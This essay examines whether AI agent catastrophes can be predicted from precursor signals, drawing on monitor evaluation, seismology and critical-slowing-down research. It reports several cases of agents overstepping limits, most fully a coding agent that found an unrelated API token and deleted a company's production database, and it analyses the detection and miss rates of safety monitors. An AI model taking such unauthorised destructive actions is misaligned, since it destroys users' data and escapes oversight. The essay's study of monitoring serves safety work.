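# Predicting an AI agent's approach to catastrophe from precursor signals

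## What counts as a warning of an unseen catastrophe?

Failure prediction for AI agents means detecting from an agent's observable behaviour that it is heading for serious harm, early enough to stop it. An agent is an AI system that takes a sequence of actions in an environment, such as a robot controller or a language model that runs commands on a computer. A catastrophe here is a failure that causes irreversible harm. Catastrophes without precedent are the hardest to predict because there are no earlier examples to search for warning signs.

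Several fields have worked on versions of this problem. Ecologists and climate scientists look for critical slowing down, in which some systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they near a tipping point. Seismologists and volcanologists have a long record of successful and failed forecasts. Machine-learning researchers build detectors of out-of-distribution inputs (inputs unlike a model's training data) and systems that try to predict the failures of robots and language-model agents. All these fields rely on some kind of monitor, a system that watches an agent or a natural process and raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold.

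### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations and payments for car-rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident. The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and ran Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. It searched for an API token, a string of characters that authorises commands to an outside service, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It used the token to send Railway, the company that hosted the database, a single command that deleted a storage volume in nine seconds.

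Railway describes the deletion working the same way. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the interface ran such deletions immediately, "with no way to undo it", although the company's web dashboard gave users 48 hours to reverse the same action. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and Tom's Hardware reports that the data was recovered on 27 April.

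The PocketOS deletion was not a catastrophe, though for about three days Crane had good reason to think it was. Whether harm is reversible depends on the surrounding system as well as on the action. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists deleting data, sending communications and starting financial transactions as irreversible. That is a sensible first classification, but in this case the same deletion was reversible through the dashboard and apparently final through the programming interface.

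Other agents have caused losses with no recovery on record. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* describes a July 2025 failure of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. After a command to create a directory failed, the agent moved a user's files as if the directory existed, reportedly overwriting all but one of them. In June 2026 a Cursor user reported, in *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, that a command meant to remove one empty folder had deleted about 200 gigabytes, forcing the user to reinstall Windows.

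A monitor at PocketOS could have registered three possible warnings before the volume was deleted. The earliest, the credential mismatch, is nearly worthless as a sign because trouble with credentials is ordinary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that when the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped of its own accord, 12% of those stops were to request missing credentials, tokens or access. The search for a token in unrelated files is more telling. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case from the company's incident log, in which an agent hit an authentication error and began to search configuration files for other tokens. Anthropic built its own monitor to block that search. The last warning, the delete command itself, is the most specific but leaves the least time to intervene.

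A precursor is an observable change that is more frequent before a failure than at other times. To call the token search a precursor, we would need to know how often agents search for tokens and nothing bad follows, and neither Crane nor Abdelwahab gives such a count. The text that Crane calls the agent's confession, in which it listed the rules it had broken, is not a precursor because the agent produced it on request after the deletion.

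Lead time is the time between an alarm and the failure it warns of. The lead time a monitor needs depends on who or what responds to the alarm. A person needs minutes to read an alert and act on it, so an alarm at the delete command would have come too late for Crane. An automatic gate that holds each command until a monitor has scored it needs almost no lead time.

A signal predicts a failure only if it comes before the harm begins; after that, it can only help detect the failure. When the C:\ drive was lost, the destructive command ran at 21:56. Cursor's log recorded at 22:09 that a folder it was watching had disappeared, and the user noticed the damage at around 23:00. Both of these were detections. Prediction would have required an alarm before 21:56. The agent described the command as removing an empty desktop folder, so its description gave no warning. The only sign of danger was in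 the command's text, which had incorrectly nested quotation marks.

The signs a monitor can use also depend on the data it receives. Anthropic's monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the results of those commands, so that hostile text in a file or web page cannot influence it. A monitor of this design would have seen the PocketOS token search but not the failure message that preceded the loss of the Gemini user's files.

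### Three meanings of "never seen"

A failure can be unseen simply because this instance has not happened yet, although similar ones have. PocketOS is one example. Nine months earlier, Fortune (2025) had reported that an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The C:\ deletion is another example, because a reply to the user's report described the quoting fault as behaviour the Cursor team already knew about on Windows. For failures like these, the builders of a monitor can collect earlier cases, look for what came before them, and measure how many the monitor would have caught.

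A known kind of failure can also turn up in a new setting. In a small example from the same Cursor thread, the editor's feature for confirming deletions mainly catches `rm`, the delete command on Unix-like systems, so it gives little protection on Windows, where the equivalent command has another name. Moving an agent from software to hospital records or supply chains would be a larger change. Its builders could still learn from past failures, but they would have no direct measurements from the new setting and would have to assume that signs measured elsewhere carry over.

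Developers have no examples of a new kind of failure, so they cannot measure how often a monitor catches it, though they can run the monitor on harmless cases and count its false alarms. Any confidence that it would catch the failure has to come indirectly, from a theory of how systems break down, from the idea that dangerous situations look unfamiliar, or from success against failures that somebody judges to be similar enough. Developers therefore have less evidence that a monitor will work in a new setting than on a new instance of a known failure, and they have the least evidence that it will work on a new kind of failure.

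Whether any incident counts as new depends on how narrowly one describes it. The Gemini loss came from moving files, so it was a new kind of failure for a monitor built to look for delete commands, but a familiar one for a monitor built to check whether data would survive a command. It is more useful to ask whether earlier cases would have led the monitor's builders to include the relevant sign.

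### How to score a monitor

The detection rate is the share of failures for which the monitor raises an alarm in time; the rest are misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases in which it raises an alarm. Lowering the alarm threshold improves detection but makes false alarms more common. Anthropic's two-stage monitor is an example of this trade-off. It uses a quick filter that errs towards blocking, then a slower check of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents and missed 6.6% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised. Adding the second stage reduced false alarms to 0.4% but increased misses to 17%.

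The final false-alarm rate is more certain than the final miss rate because it is based on thousands of cases. The miss rate is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so its standard 95% interval runs from roughly 8% to 30%. This imbalance is usual even for known kinds of failure, because dangerous behaviour is much rarer than harmless behaviour.

A third measure, the false-alarm ratio, is easy to confuse with the false-alarm rate. It is the share of alarms that no failure follows, and it depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how often the failure occurs among all cases watched. Suppose that one run of an agent in 10,000 ends in catastrophe, and that a monitor detects 90% of catastrophes with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Over a million runs the counts are these:

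| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless run | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,089 alarms, 90 (0.9%) are true, so the false-alarm ratio is above 99%. Better detection barely helps, because a monitor that caught all 100 catastrophes would still be right in only 1% of its alarms. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one harmless run in 11,000.

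The base rate of catastrophe among agents is unknown, but Anthropic has estimated the rate of a broader category, irreversible actions. Using its own model as the classifier, it found that 0.8% of 998,481 sampled actions on its public interface appeared irreversible, and it gives an email to a customer as an example. A monitor that raised an alarm at every such action would raise about 8,000 alarms in this sample, nearly all of them over actions as ordinary as that email.

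The false-alarm rate also depends on what counts as a case. Anthropic's 0.4% applies to single actions. If an agent takes 100 actions in a run, and each has an independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm, about a third of harmless runs will contain at least one. Anthropic can tolerate this because a blocked action usually requires only one retry. Whether a poor false-alarm ratio is acceptable depends on how much disruption each alarm causes compared with the harm it might prevent. People who face too many prompts also tend to approve them without checking, and Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests.

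Machine-learning papers often summarize a monitor's performance with one number, the AUROC. It is the chance that the monitor scores a random failing case above a random harmless one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is convenient for comparing methods because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it takes no account of the base rate. If the monitor in the table gives only a yes or a no, its AUROC is 0.945, the average of its detection rate (0.90) and the share of harmless runs it leaves alone (0.99). Many readers would consider that excellent, even though 99 in 100 of the monitor's alarms are false.

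Because earthquakes do not come in separate runs, seismologists measure alarms by the time they cover. *Earthquake Prediction* (2008) treats forecasting as a series of decisions in which the forecaster uses the information available to choose an alarm level, possibly none, for each coming interval. The error diagram, or Molchan diagram, plots two error rates, the share of earthquakes missed against the share of time spent under alarm. A forecaster who never raises an alarm misses every earthquake, while a constant alarm misses none but gives no information about when they will occur. Random guessing falls on the straight line between these extremes, and skilled forecasting produces a curve below it.

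*Aperiodicity in one-way Markov cycles and repeat times of large earthquakes* (2011) gives a simple rule that illustrates the diagram. The alarm goes on a fixed number of time steps after the last earthquake and stays on until the next. On an imaginary fault whose earthquakes come 8, 10 or 12 steps apart, equally often, an alarm that goes on after step 9 misses the earthquakes that come at step 8, a third of the total. Over one cycle of each length, the alarm is on for 0, 1 and 3 steps, a total of 4 out of 30, or 13% of the time. Random alarms covering the same 13% would miss 87% of the earthquakes. The rule does much better than random alarms, but it can't be used until one earthquake has happened.

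*ANADEF* (2026), a forecasting paper, derives two more measures from the diagram. Probability gain is the detection rate divided by the share of time or area under alarm, which for the imaginary fault is 67% over 13%, or 5. Probability difference is the detection rate minus that share, or 0.53. The paper warns that the gain can become extremely large in small samples when alarms cover very little time or area. A method that catches the only earthquake on record with an alarm lasting a thousandth of the time has a gain of 1,000.

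Forecasters who raise alarms for particular places as well as times have to decide what counts as random guessing. *Space-Time Earthquake Prediction* (2008) extends the diagram to such alarms. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) explains that the horizontal axis can treat all places alike or weight each by its past rate of earthquakes. With equal weights, a method gets credit just for raising alarms where earthquakes are known to be common. The same problem arises with agents. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever an agent had access to a production database would beat random guessing even if it used no information about how agents behave before they fail.

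The area above the curve is an overall skill score, and guessing scores 0.5. When failures are rare, almost all the time under alarm is harmless, so the horizontal axis nearly equals the false-alarm rate and the skill score nearly equals the AUROC. This makes results from seismology and machine learning easier to compare, even though the two fields use different terms.

### Three kinds of test

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what the people who produced them already knew. In a retrospective test, researchers apply a method to past events whose dates they already know. They can try several signals, thresholds and time windows and keep whatever fits, often without noticing it. The reading of the PocketOS case above is also retrospective. The token search stands out from everything else the agent did that afternoon once we know that the volume is gone.

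A pseudo-prospective test also uses past events, but the researchers withhold those events while they build the method and test it on them only once it is finished. This removes the crudest form of hindsight but not subtler ones, since the researchers may know roughly what the withheld events were like, or may adjust the method after a disappointing score.

Anthropic's evaluation falls short of this standard on the side that matters most. The 52 dangerous actions came from past sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, and the company tuned the first-stage filter on that same set, so the filter's 6.6% miss rate probably understates the true rate. The 17% miss rate for the whole system could also be too low, though Anthropic's willingness to publish such an unimpressive figure lends it some credibility.

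In a prospective test, the tester fixes the forecast before the outcome exists, so knowledge of the outcome cannot influence it. This makes the prospective test the most trustworthy of the three, but also the slowest. If one run in 10,000 ends in catastrophe, a tester would need about 520,000 runs to collect as many failures as Anthropic's 52.

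## Why might a system slow down before it collapses?

Critical slowing down is the best-known candidate warning sign derived from theory instead of from earlier collapses. An observer can measure how slowly a system recovers from small disturbances without ever having seen it collapse.

Marten Scheffer and colleagues brought the theory and early evidence together in a 2009 review in *Nature*. Dakos (2011) adapts the review as a chapter in *Expecting the Unexpected*. The usual picture is a ball in a valley. The ball stands for the state of the system, and the bottom of the valley for its equilibrium, the state it returns to after a small push. As conditions worsen, the valley gets shallower, so the ball rolls back more slowly. Eventually the valley disappears and the ball rolls into another one.

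Dakos's main example is shallow lakes. Water plants keep the water clear, and clear water helps the plants grow, so a lake can absorb a lot of nutrients before it turns murky. Once the plants are gone, other feedbacks keep the water murky even if nutrients are cut to just below the old threshold, so this type of collapse is hard to undo.

### From slow recovery to larger fluctuations

Suppose a system moves back toward equilibrium at a speed proportional to its distance x from it, so that dx/dt = −rx. At time t after a single push, x has shrunk to e^(−rt) of its initial value. The disturbance halves in about 0.7 units of time if r = 1, but takes about 7 units if r = 0.1.

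Most systems receive small pushes all the time. Suppose that in each short time h the system gets a random push with an average of zero and a variance of s²h, unrelated to any earlier push. In the same time the pull multiplies x by 1 − rh. The variances of unrelated quantities add, so a variance of V becomes

V(1 − rh)² + s²h ≈ V − 2rhV + s²h.

The last two terms cancel when 2rV = s², so the variance stops changing at V = s²/(2r). This variance is larger when the pull is weaker because the effects of more pushes accumulate.

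Autocorrelation is the correlation between x now and x a time d later. Over that time, the present displacement shrinks to e^(−rd) times its size, and the rest of the new value comes from later pushes that are unrelated to it. The autocorrelation is therefore e^(−rd). If d = 1 and r falls from 1 to 0.1, the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90 and the variance rises from 0.5s² to 5s².

Mathematicians call this model the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, and most work on early-warning signals depends on it. It also gives a reason to measure both variance and autocorrelation. Stronger pushes (a larger s) raise only the variance, while a weaker pull raises both.

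### Why the pull vanishes at a tipping point

The saddle-node bifurcation explains why r should fall before a collapse. In this bifurcation, a stable equilibrium meets an unstable one and both disappear. Its simplest form is dx/dt = m − x², where m stands for outside conditions that are slowly getting worse.

While m is positive, x stops changing at two values, √m and −√m. The rate of change is negative just above √m and positive just below it, so the system returns to √m from either side. The signs are reversed around −√m, which is the edge of the valley. If the system is pushed below that point, x keeps decreasing without limit.

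To find the rate of recovery, write x = √m + u, where u is a small displacement. Then

du/dt = m − (√m + u)² = −2√m·u − u².

When u is small, u² is much smaller, so we can ignore it. This leaves the equation from the previous section, with r = 2√m. As m falls to zero, so does r, and the formulas give a variance that approaches infinity and an autocorrelation that approaches 1. When m is negative, there is no equilibrium.

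Because r varies with the square root of m, most of the rise in variance comes late, which shortens the lead time. If m falls steadily from 1 to 0, r has only halved and the variance has only doubled when three-quarters of the approach is over. The variance reaches ten times its starting value when 99% of the approach is over. Still, r starts falling as soon as m does, which is consistent with Dakos's report that slowing down begins far from the tipping point in various models.

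### The standard detector

In *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change* (2008), Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues looked for slowing down in records of ancient climate, using a procedure they developed and many later researchers have followed. They first cut each record off just before the known shift, because points from the shift would inflate the autocorrelation. They then interpolated between the measurements to get values evenly spaced in time.

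Next they removed the trend by drawing a smooth curve through the record and keeping only the differences from it. Each point on the curve is an average of its neighbours, weighted by closeness. Without this step, a slow drift would make neighbouring values alike, which would look like slowing down. If the curve is too flexible, it follows the slow fluctuations as well, and subtracting it removes the signal the detector is meant to measure.

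They then took a window half as long as the record and estimated the autocorrelation inside it by fitting each value as a multiple of the one before. They moved the window forward one measurement at a time, repeating the estimate, until it reached the end of the record. A record of 400 measurements gives 201 windows. Other researchers compute the variance in the same windows.

The last step reduces the series of estimates to one number, Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of pairs of windows in which the later estimate is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. Autocorrelations of 0.50, 0.55, 0.53 and 0.60 make six pairs, of which five rise and one falls, so tau is 4/6, or 0.67. A tau of 1 means that every estimate is higher than the one before, though the total rise may be tiny.

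Long windows also weaken the signal. Suppose that m falls steadily to zero at the end of the record. The formula for the variance goes to infinity there, but the average variance over the second half of the record is only 2.4 times the average over the first half. Shorter windows follow the rise more closely but give noisier estimates. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, also point out that the method contradicts itself, because averaging over a window treats the system as unchanging within it, while the purpose is to find out whether the system is changing.

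They also warn against the usual significance test for tau, which assumes independent estimates. Neighbouring windows in the 400-point record share 199 of their 200 measurements, so their estimates are far from independent, and with enough data almost any record will test as significant. Dakos and colleagues dealt with this by generating 1,000 artificial series with the same mean, variance and autocorrelation as the real one but no slowing down, and counting how many had a tau at least as high. They also tried shuffled copies of the data, but these are a poor comparison because shuffling destroys the natural autocorrelation.

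This test is retrospective because it cuts the record at a known shift. A live monitor has no known shift to cut at, so it must recalculate tau as measurements arrive, and somebody must decide in advance how high tau should be to trigger an alarm.

### What the derivation takes for granted

The fluctuations settle at the variance in the formula only if conditions change slowly compared with the system's recovery. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, add that the random pushes must be fast compared with recovery. The first requirement inevitably fails close to the tipping point, because recovery takes longer and longer while the time left runs out. Ritchie and Sieber (2016), in *Early-warning indicators in the dynamic regime*, calculated that both statistics stay below the values the formulas give when conditions change too fast, so the warning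 is weaker when there is less time to use it.

The noise must also be small, because the derivation ignored u². In one of Ritchie and Sieber's examples, the parameter that corresponds to m falls from 1 to 0.25 and stops, so the system never reaches the tipping point, but noise still has about an 80% chance of making it collapse along the way. According to the simple formula, the variance only doubles during that fall, so an observer who waited for a dramatic rise would usually be too late.

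The type of noise matters too. *Early warning signs of critical transitions: The α-stable case* (2023) shows that when extreme pushes are much more common than in a bell curve, the variance has no finite value to settle at and can appear to rise while conditions stay constant. Measuring both statistics does not reliably prevent false signals either. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) notes that both can rise in a system with no tipping point if the noise is correlated over time and its properties change.

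The derivation also assumes a smooth tipping point dominated by a single slow direction. In the saddle-node form, the rate of return to the bottom of the valley and the distance from there to the edge both equal 2√m, so they shrink together. Other collapses may not work this way. Sawing down the rim of a bowl makes it easier to knock out a ball at the bottom, but the ball still rolls back from small pushes as fast as before.

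Finally, the observer has to record something that slows down. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen analyse a measurement that mixes the slowing variable with an unrelated one whose fluctuations never change. Suppose the unrelated part starts with ten times the variance of the slowing part, m falls steadily to zero, and a 50% rise in total variance triggers an alarm. The alarm would come 98% of the way to the tipping point, compared with 56% if the observer recorded the slowing variable alone.

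Even a variable that takes part in the collapse may not become more variable beforehand. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen also model a system with inertia, like a heavy ball moving through a thick liquid. As the tipping point approaches, the variance of the ball's position grows without limit, but the variance of its velocity stays the same. For an AI agent, nobody can know in advance which of the many measurable quantities, if any, will behave like the position.

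### Collapses that give no such warning

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) divides tipping into three types by cause: a bifurcation, noise, or change that is too fast. Other researchers treat sudden shocks separately and distinguish bifurcations that cause a jump from those that do not. Combining these distinctions gives the following classification.

| Transition | What happens beforehand | Abrupt jump? | Slowing down expected? |
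|---|---|---|---|
| Saddle-node bifurcation | The pull towards equilibrium weakens to nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Transcritical bifurcation | The pull weakens to nothing while the equilibrium moves smoothly | Usually not | Yes |
| Noise-induced | Conditions stay the same | Yes | No |
| Rate-induced | The equilibrium moves too fast for the system to follow | Yes | Not reliably |
| Sudden shock | Nothing need change until the shock | Yes | No |

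In a noise-induced transition, a chance run of pushes carries the system over the edge of a valley that has not changed. Since r is constant, the expected variance and autocorrelation are constant too. The ecologist John Drake still suggested that such transitions might be predictable, because both statistics tend to rise in records that end in a transition. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, tested this by simulating a system with a single valley, so it could not tip into another. They selected the runs that by chance strayed unusually far from equilibrium and found the same rises in variance and autocorrelation just before the extreme point.

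They explain that large excursions are rare but quick. A system may go a very long time without one, but when one comes, most of the steps go in the same direction, which raises both statistics. The signal is the start of the excursion, so it gives almost no lead time, and it looks the same whether or not the system has a tipping point. Selecting records because they ended in a collapse also makes the method look better than it is. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) examines this error, which affects many tests on real data.

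Rate-induced tipping can be pictured as a ball in a valley that keeps its shape but slides sideways. If the valley moves at speed v, the ball trails the bottom by a distance v/r, where the valley's pull matches that speed. The ball stays in the valley as long as v/r is less than R, the distance from the bottom to the edge, and is left behind if the valley moves any faster. Because r stays the same, the ball fluctuates around its trailing position just as it would around the bottom of a valley at rest. In a simple model of the Earth's temperature, Ashwin and colleagues applied the same change in conditions at two speeds. At a rate of 0.18 per year the temperature returned to equilibrium, and at 0.19 it never did.

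That argument assumes a pull that grows in proportion to distance right up to the edge. In the saddle-node form the pull weakens towards the edge, so a ball that trails far behind recovers more slowly. Ritchie and Sieber (2015), in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, found that variance and autocorrelation then rise, but with a delay. The clear rise came after the valley had reached its top speed, though before the most likely moment of escape. Rate-induced tipping can therefore produce these signals. The bigger problem is that they may not separate dangerous cases from safe ones. In simulations by Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping*, both statistics rose in runs that tipped and in runs that did not. A measure of how badly the system was keeping up with its equilibrium separated them better.

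A sudden shock can cause a collapse without any slowing beforehand. Boettiger and Hastings give the example of a jump in fishing that pushes a fish population past its threshold. A fast and lasting change in conditions can have the same effect, because the stable state disappears before anyone can measure a trend. The deletion of the PocketOS database by a single command looks like such a case. There is no reason to think the database was recovering more slowly from small disturbances that afternoon. If there was anything to detect, it was in the agent's behaviour, and the theory does not establish whether an agent slows down measurably before it issues such a command.

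Shocks and gradual decline can also combine. Dakos describes how overfishing and pollution had put Caribbean coral reefs under growing stress for years. The corals appeared to recover from a hurricane in 1981, as they had from many before. A couple of years later a disease killed almost all the sea urchins that grazed on algae, the algae spread, and the corals crashed. Slower recovery might in principle have revealed that the reefs were becoming more fragile, but no statistic computed from the corals could have predicted the disease.

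### Slowing down without a catastrophe

The pull can also weaken to zero without a disaster following, as in the transcritical bifurcation in the table. Suppose a population obeys dx/dt = x(m − x), where m is its growth rate when the population is small. While m is positive, the population settles at x = m, and the method used above for the saddle-node gives a recovery rate of r = m. As m falls to zero, so does the recovery rate, and variance and autocorrelation rise as the theory predicts for constant noise. But the population declines smoothly instead of jumping, and if m rises again before the last individual dies, the population grows back along the same path.

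A gradual transition can still be harmful, as when a population dwindles to zero. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, found this kind of transition in three models of honeybee colonies, where the colony shrinks to nothing as more foraging bees die. In such cases, however, the average population also declines, which gives anyone who can count the bees a clearer warning than the fluctuations do. Dakos adds that a weaker form of slowing down can occur near thresholds where a system changes quickly but reversibly, without a catastrophic bifurcation. *Early warning signals* (2013) shows rapid shifts, bifurcations and critical slowing down as three partly overlapping circles.

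A system can also slow down as it approaches a real tipping point but never collapse, because conditions stop getting worse. The statistics measure how weak the pull toward equilibrium has become, not what outside conditions will do next. A system can even recover after crossing the tipping point. In another of Ritchie and Sieber's examples, the parameter passes the bifurcation briefly and then turns back. Without noise, the system has not moved far enough to escape by the time the valley reappears, so it returns to equilibrium.

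## How well do slowing-down signals predict real collapses?

The best results for slowing-down signals come from experiments in which researchers caused the collapse themselves. They knew conditions were getting worse, could make the change slow, and could compare the system with a similar one they left alone.

### Collapses caused on purpose

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which researchers added largemouth bass, a predatory fish, to a lake dominated by small plankton-eating fish. The lake started with 39 adult bass, and the researchers added 12 in 2008 and 30 in 2009. The bass produced about 1,300 young. By August 2010 the small fish had become scarce and the lake resembled a neighbouring one that bass already dominated. The researchers measured chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, throughout the experiment and calculated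 its variance and recovery rate over the previous 28 days. For parts of 2009 and 2010 the variance was much higher than in the neighbouring lake, and the recovery rate fell close to zero.

These signals appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing, but after it had begun to change, so that interval is not comparable to the lead time before a sudden failure. Carpenter and colleagues report no alarm threshold, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate. They describe their conditions as ideal for detecting the signals.

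A later experiment did set thresholds in advance. In 2015 Michael Pace and colleagues gradually fertilised Peter Lake in Michigan, where sensors took readings every five minutes, according to *Time scale of resilience loss*. The University of Virginia reports that they stopped adding nutrients once the readings crossed the thresholds, and that algae growth quickly declined. A large bloom formed in another lake that they kept fertilising. Pace said the warnings came more than two weeks before that bloom.

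This was close to a prospective test, and it showed that people could act on the alarm in time. But because they stopped the fertiliser, they could not check whether the alarm in Peter Lake was correct. The evidence that a bloom was coming is that one developed in the other lake. Weak blooms produced few alarms, according to the researchers' summary for the Australian Society for Limnology (2017).

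Experiments on laboratory populations are easier to repeat. Yeast cells break down sucrose cooperatively, so a population that becomes too sparse cannot feed itself and dies out. Researchers can push a population towards that point by diluting it more heavily, which acts like a higher death rate. In *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, a yeast population was stable at a dilution factor of 1,400 and went extinct at 1,600. Fitting a model to the data gave a tipping point of about 1,505. Near that point, the measurements became noisier and the researchers had to watch for longer to tell whether the population was stable, so even with full control over the conditions, they could not locate the threshold precisely by observation alone.

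### Error rates when the theory holds

Boettiger and Hastings estimated how often the variance signal would be wrong if the theory's assumptions were true. They used a simulated population with 40 measurements, a laboratory population of water fleas with 16, and an ice-core record of the start of a glaciation with 121. They fitted two models to each record, one of a stable system and one of a system moving steadily towards a saddle-node bifurcation. They generated 500 artificial records from each model and checked how well Kendall's tau for the variance separated the two groups.

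They compared this with a likelihood method, which fits both models to a record and measures how much better the deteriorating one explains it.

| Original record | False-alarm rate at 90% detection: variance | False-alarm rate at 90% detection: likelihood | Detection at a 5% false-alarm rate: variance | Detection at a 5% false-alarm rate: likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 49% | 55% | 25% | 61% |
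| Water fleas | 81% | 35% | 5.0% | 34% |
| Glaciation | 93% | 0% | 5.4% | 100% |

A detector that guessed at random would have a 90% false-alarm rate at 90% detection, so the variance signal was useless on the glaciation records and only slightly better than guessing on the water fleas. Even at its best false-alarm rate, 49%, most alarms would be false when collapses are rare. If 50 of 1,000 monitored populations were heading for collapse, the detector would raise 45 true alarms and about 466 false ones.

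The likelihood method scored perfectly on the glaciation records, but the artificial records came from the same two models that the method chooses between. The score therefore shows that 121 measurements are enough to tell those models apart. It doesn't show whether a saddle-node bifurcation caused the glaciation. The test also favoured the variance signal, because the deteriorating records were all approaching the kind of tipping point for which the theory predicts a rise in variance.

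### The prosecutor's fallacy

Most evidence from outside the laboratory comes from past collapses, and choosing records because they ended in collapse biases that evidence. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* is named after the courtroom error of confusing the chance that an innocent person matches a description with the chance that a matching person is innocent. In 1968 the California Supreme Court reversed a conviction that relied on a calculation that a random person had less than a one in 12 million chance of matching the victim's description. At that rate, about two people in a population of 24 million innocent people would match.

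To find the equivalent error in research on collapses, Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations that die out if they fall below a threshold. They kept conditions constant, so none of the populations was approaching a bifurcation, but 266 collapsed by chance. They cut each collapsed population's record just before the collapse, while the population was still above the threshold, and calculated tau for variance and autocorrelation. Many of the values were much higher than in runs of the same model not selected for collapse.

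An example with invented numbers shows how this misleads. Suppose 10,000 populations live in constant conditions and 100 of them collapse by chance. Variance rises in 60% of the records that end just before a collapse, because they include the start of the run of bad luck that caused it, and in 20% of the others. A researcher who collects only the collapses finds the signal in 60 out of 100 and may conclude that most of these populations were losing resilience, although none were. A forecaster watching all 10,000 would see the signal in those 60 and in 1,980 populations that did not collapse, so 97% of the alarms would be false.

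Even the 60 correct alarms would be little use, because chance collapses leave almost no lead time. When the signal appears, the population is still more likely to return to equilibrium than to collapse. Cutting the records earlier is difficult without a model of the population, because nobody knows where the run toward collapse began. An earlier cut would also weaken the signal in populations that really were deteriorating.

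The likelihood method found no deterioration in any of the 266 records, although Boettiger and Hastings warn that it could be vulnerable to the same bias. Repeated experiments avoid this bias because researchers count every run, including those that end without a collapse. The studies of ancient climate shifts described earlier do not avoid it, because researchers chose the records for the shifts they contained.

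### Monitoring records from nine lakes

A fairer test on real data has to include systems that did not collapse. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O’Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) used long-term plankton records from nine lakes in several countries. They first looked for critical transitions, which are jumps between two stable states at a tipping point. Plankton numbers had to jump over time, jump in response to a small change in temperature and nutrients, and cluster around two separate levels. Only four of the 18 communities (plant and animal plankton in each lake) met all three criteria, and several others had changed abruptly without meeting them all.

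The data included 44 series from plankton communities that later tipped and 242 from communities that did not. The standard method, which uses a moving window and one type of plankton at a time, had only a 29% probability of classifying a yearly series correctly. The best approach, which combined several types of plankton and used all the data up to the present, was right 59% of the time on monthly data and 71% on yearly data. But the 95% interval for the yearly figure runs from 47% to 87%, which includes the 50% expected from a coin toss.

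Hindsight inflates these numbers, because O'Brien and colleagues tried several ways of removing trends and seasons and kept the ones that gave the most correct predictions for lakes they knew had tipped. On the other hand, they applied the signals to every type of plankton with enough data, although theory suggests that some slow down much more than others. An ecologist with a good model of a lake might choose better types to monitor. Someone watching for a first collapse usually has no such model, so testing every type is closer to their situation.

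### Honeybee colonies

A November 2026 study of honeybees by Proverbio and colleagues helps explain how a sound theory can lead to poor forecasts. It separates three requirements. Plausibility means the system can undergo a transition that slowing down should precede. Detectability means the available measurements can reveal the slowing. Predictive usefulness means the signal gives specific information about the coming collapse, early enough to act on.

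All three colony models met the first requirement, because they slow down as more foraging bees die. A single bee's health might also have a tipping point, according to a diagram of how food, parasites and other factors affect one another. However, any reliable measurement of a bee's health kills the bee, so nobody can track that health over time.

The researchers simulated a colony at ten death rates, from a safe one to one just short of collapse, and checked whether variance and autocorrelation rose from each rate to the next. With 365 days of data at each rate, they found no lasting statistically significant signal, even when they sampled the colony ten times a day. A colony that takes weeks to recover from a disturbance goes through few separate recoveries in a year, so frequent sampling could not make up for the short record. With up to 10,000 days of data at each rate, the signals became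 significant after about 1,600 days, as long as the researchers sampled more often than once every 100 days.

The 1,600 days required at each rate is more than four years. Each result also combines ten separate simulations of that length, so the real requirement is about 44 years of observation. A beekeeper would also have to deal with seasons, which the simulation leaves out.

Proverbio and colleagues tested how well the signals predict collapse in ten real hives in northern Italy in 2018. They left five colonies exposed to *Varroa* mites and treated the other five. Four of the untreated colonies collapsed, and all the treated ones survived. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes from August to November. The researchers calculated the signals using only the data available up to each date, as a live monitor would. The table shows the AUROC for each signal's trend.

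| Trend measured | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

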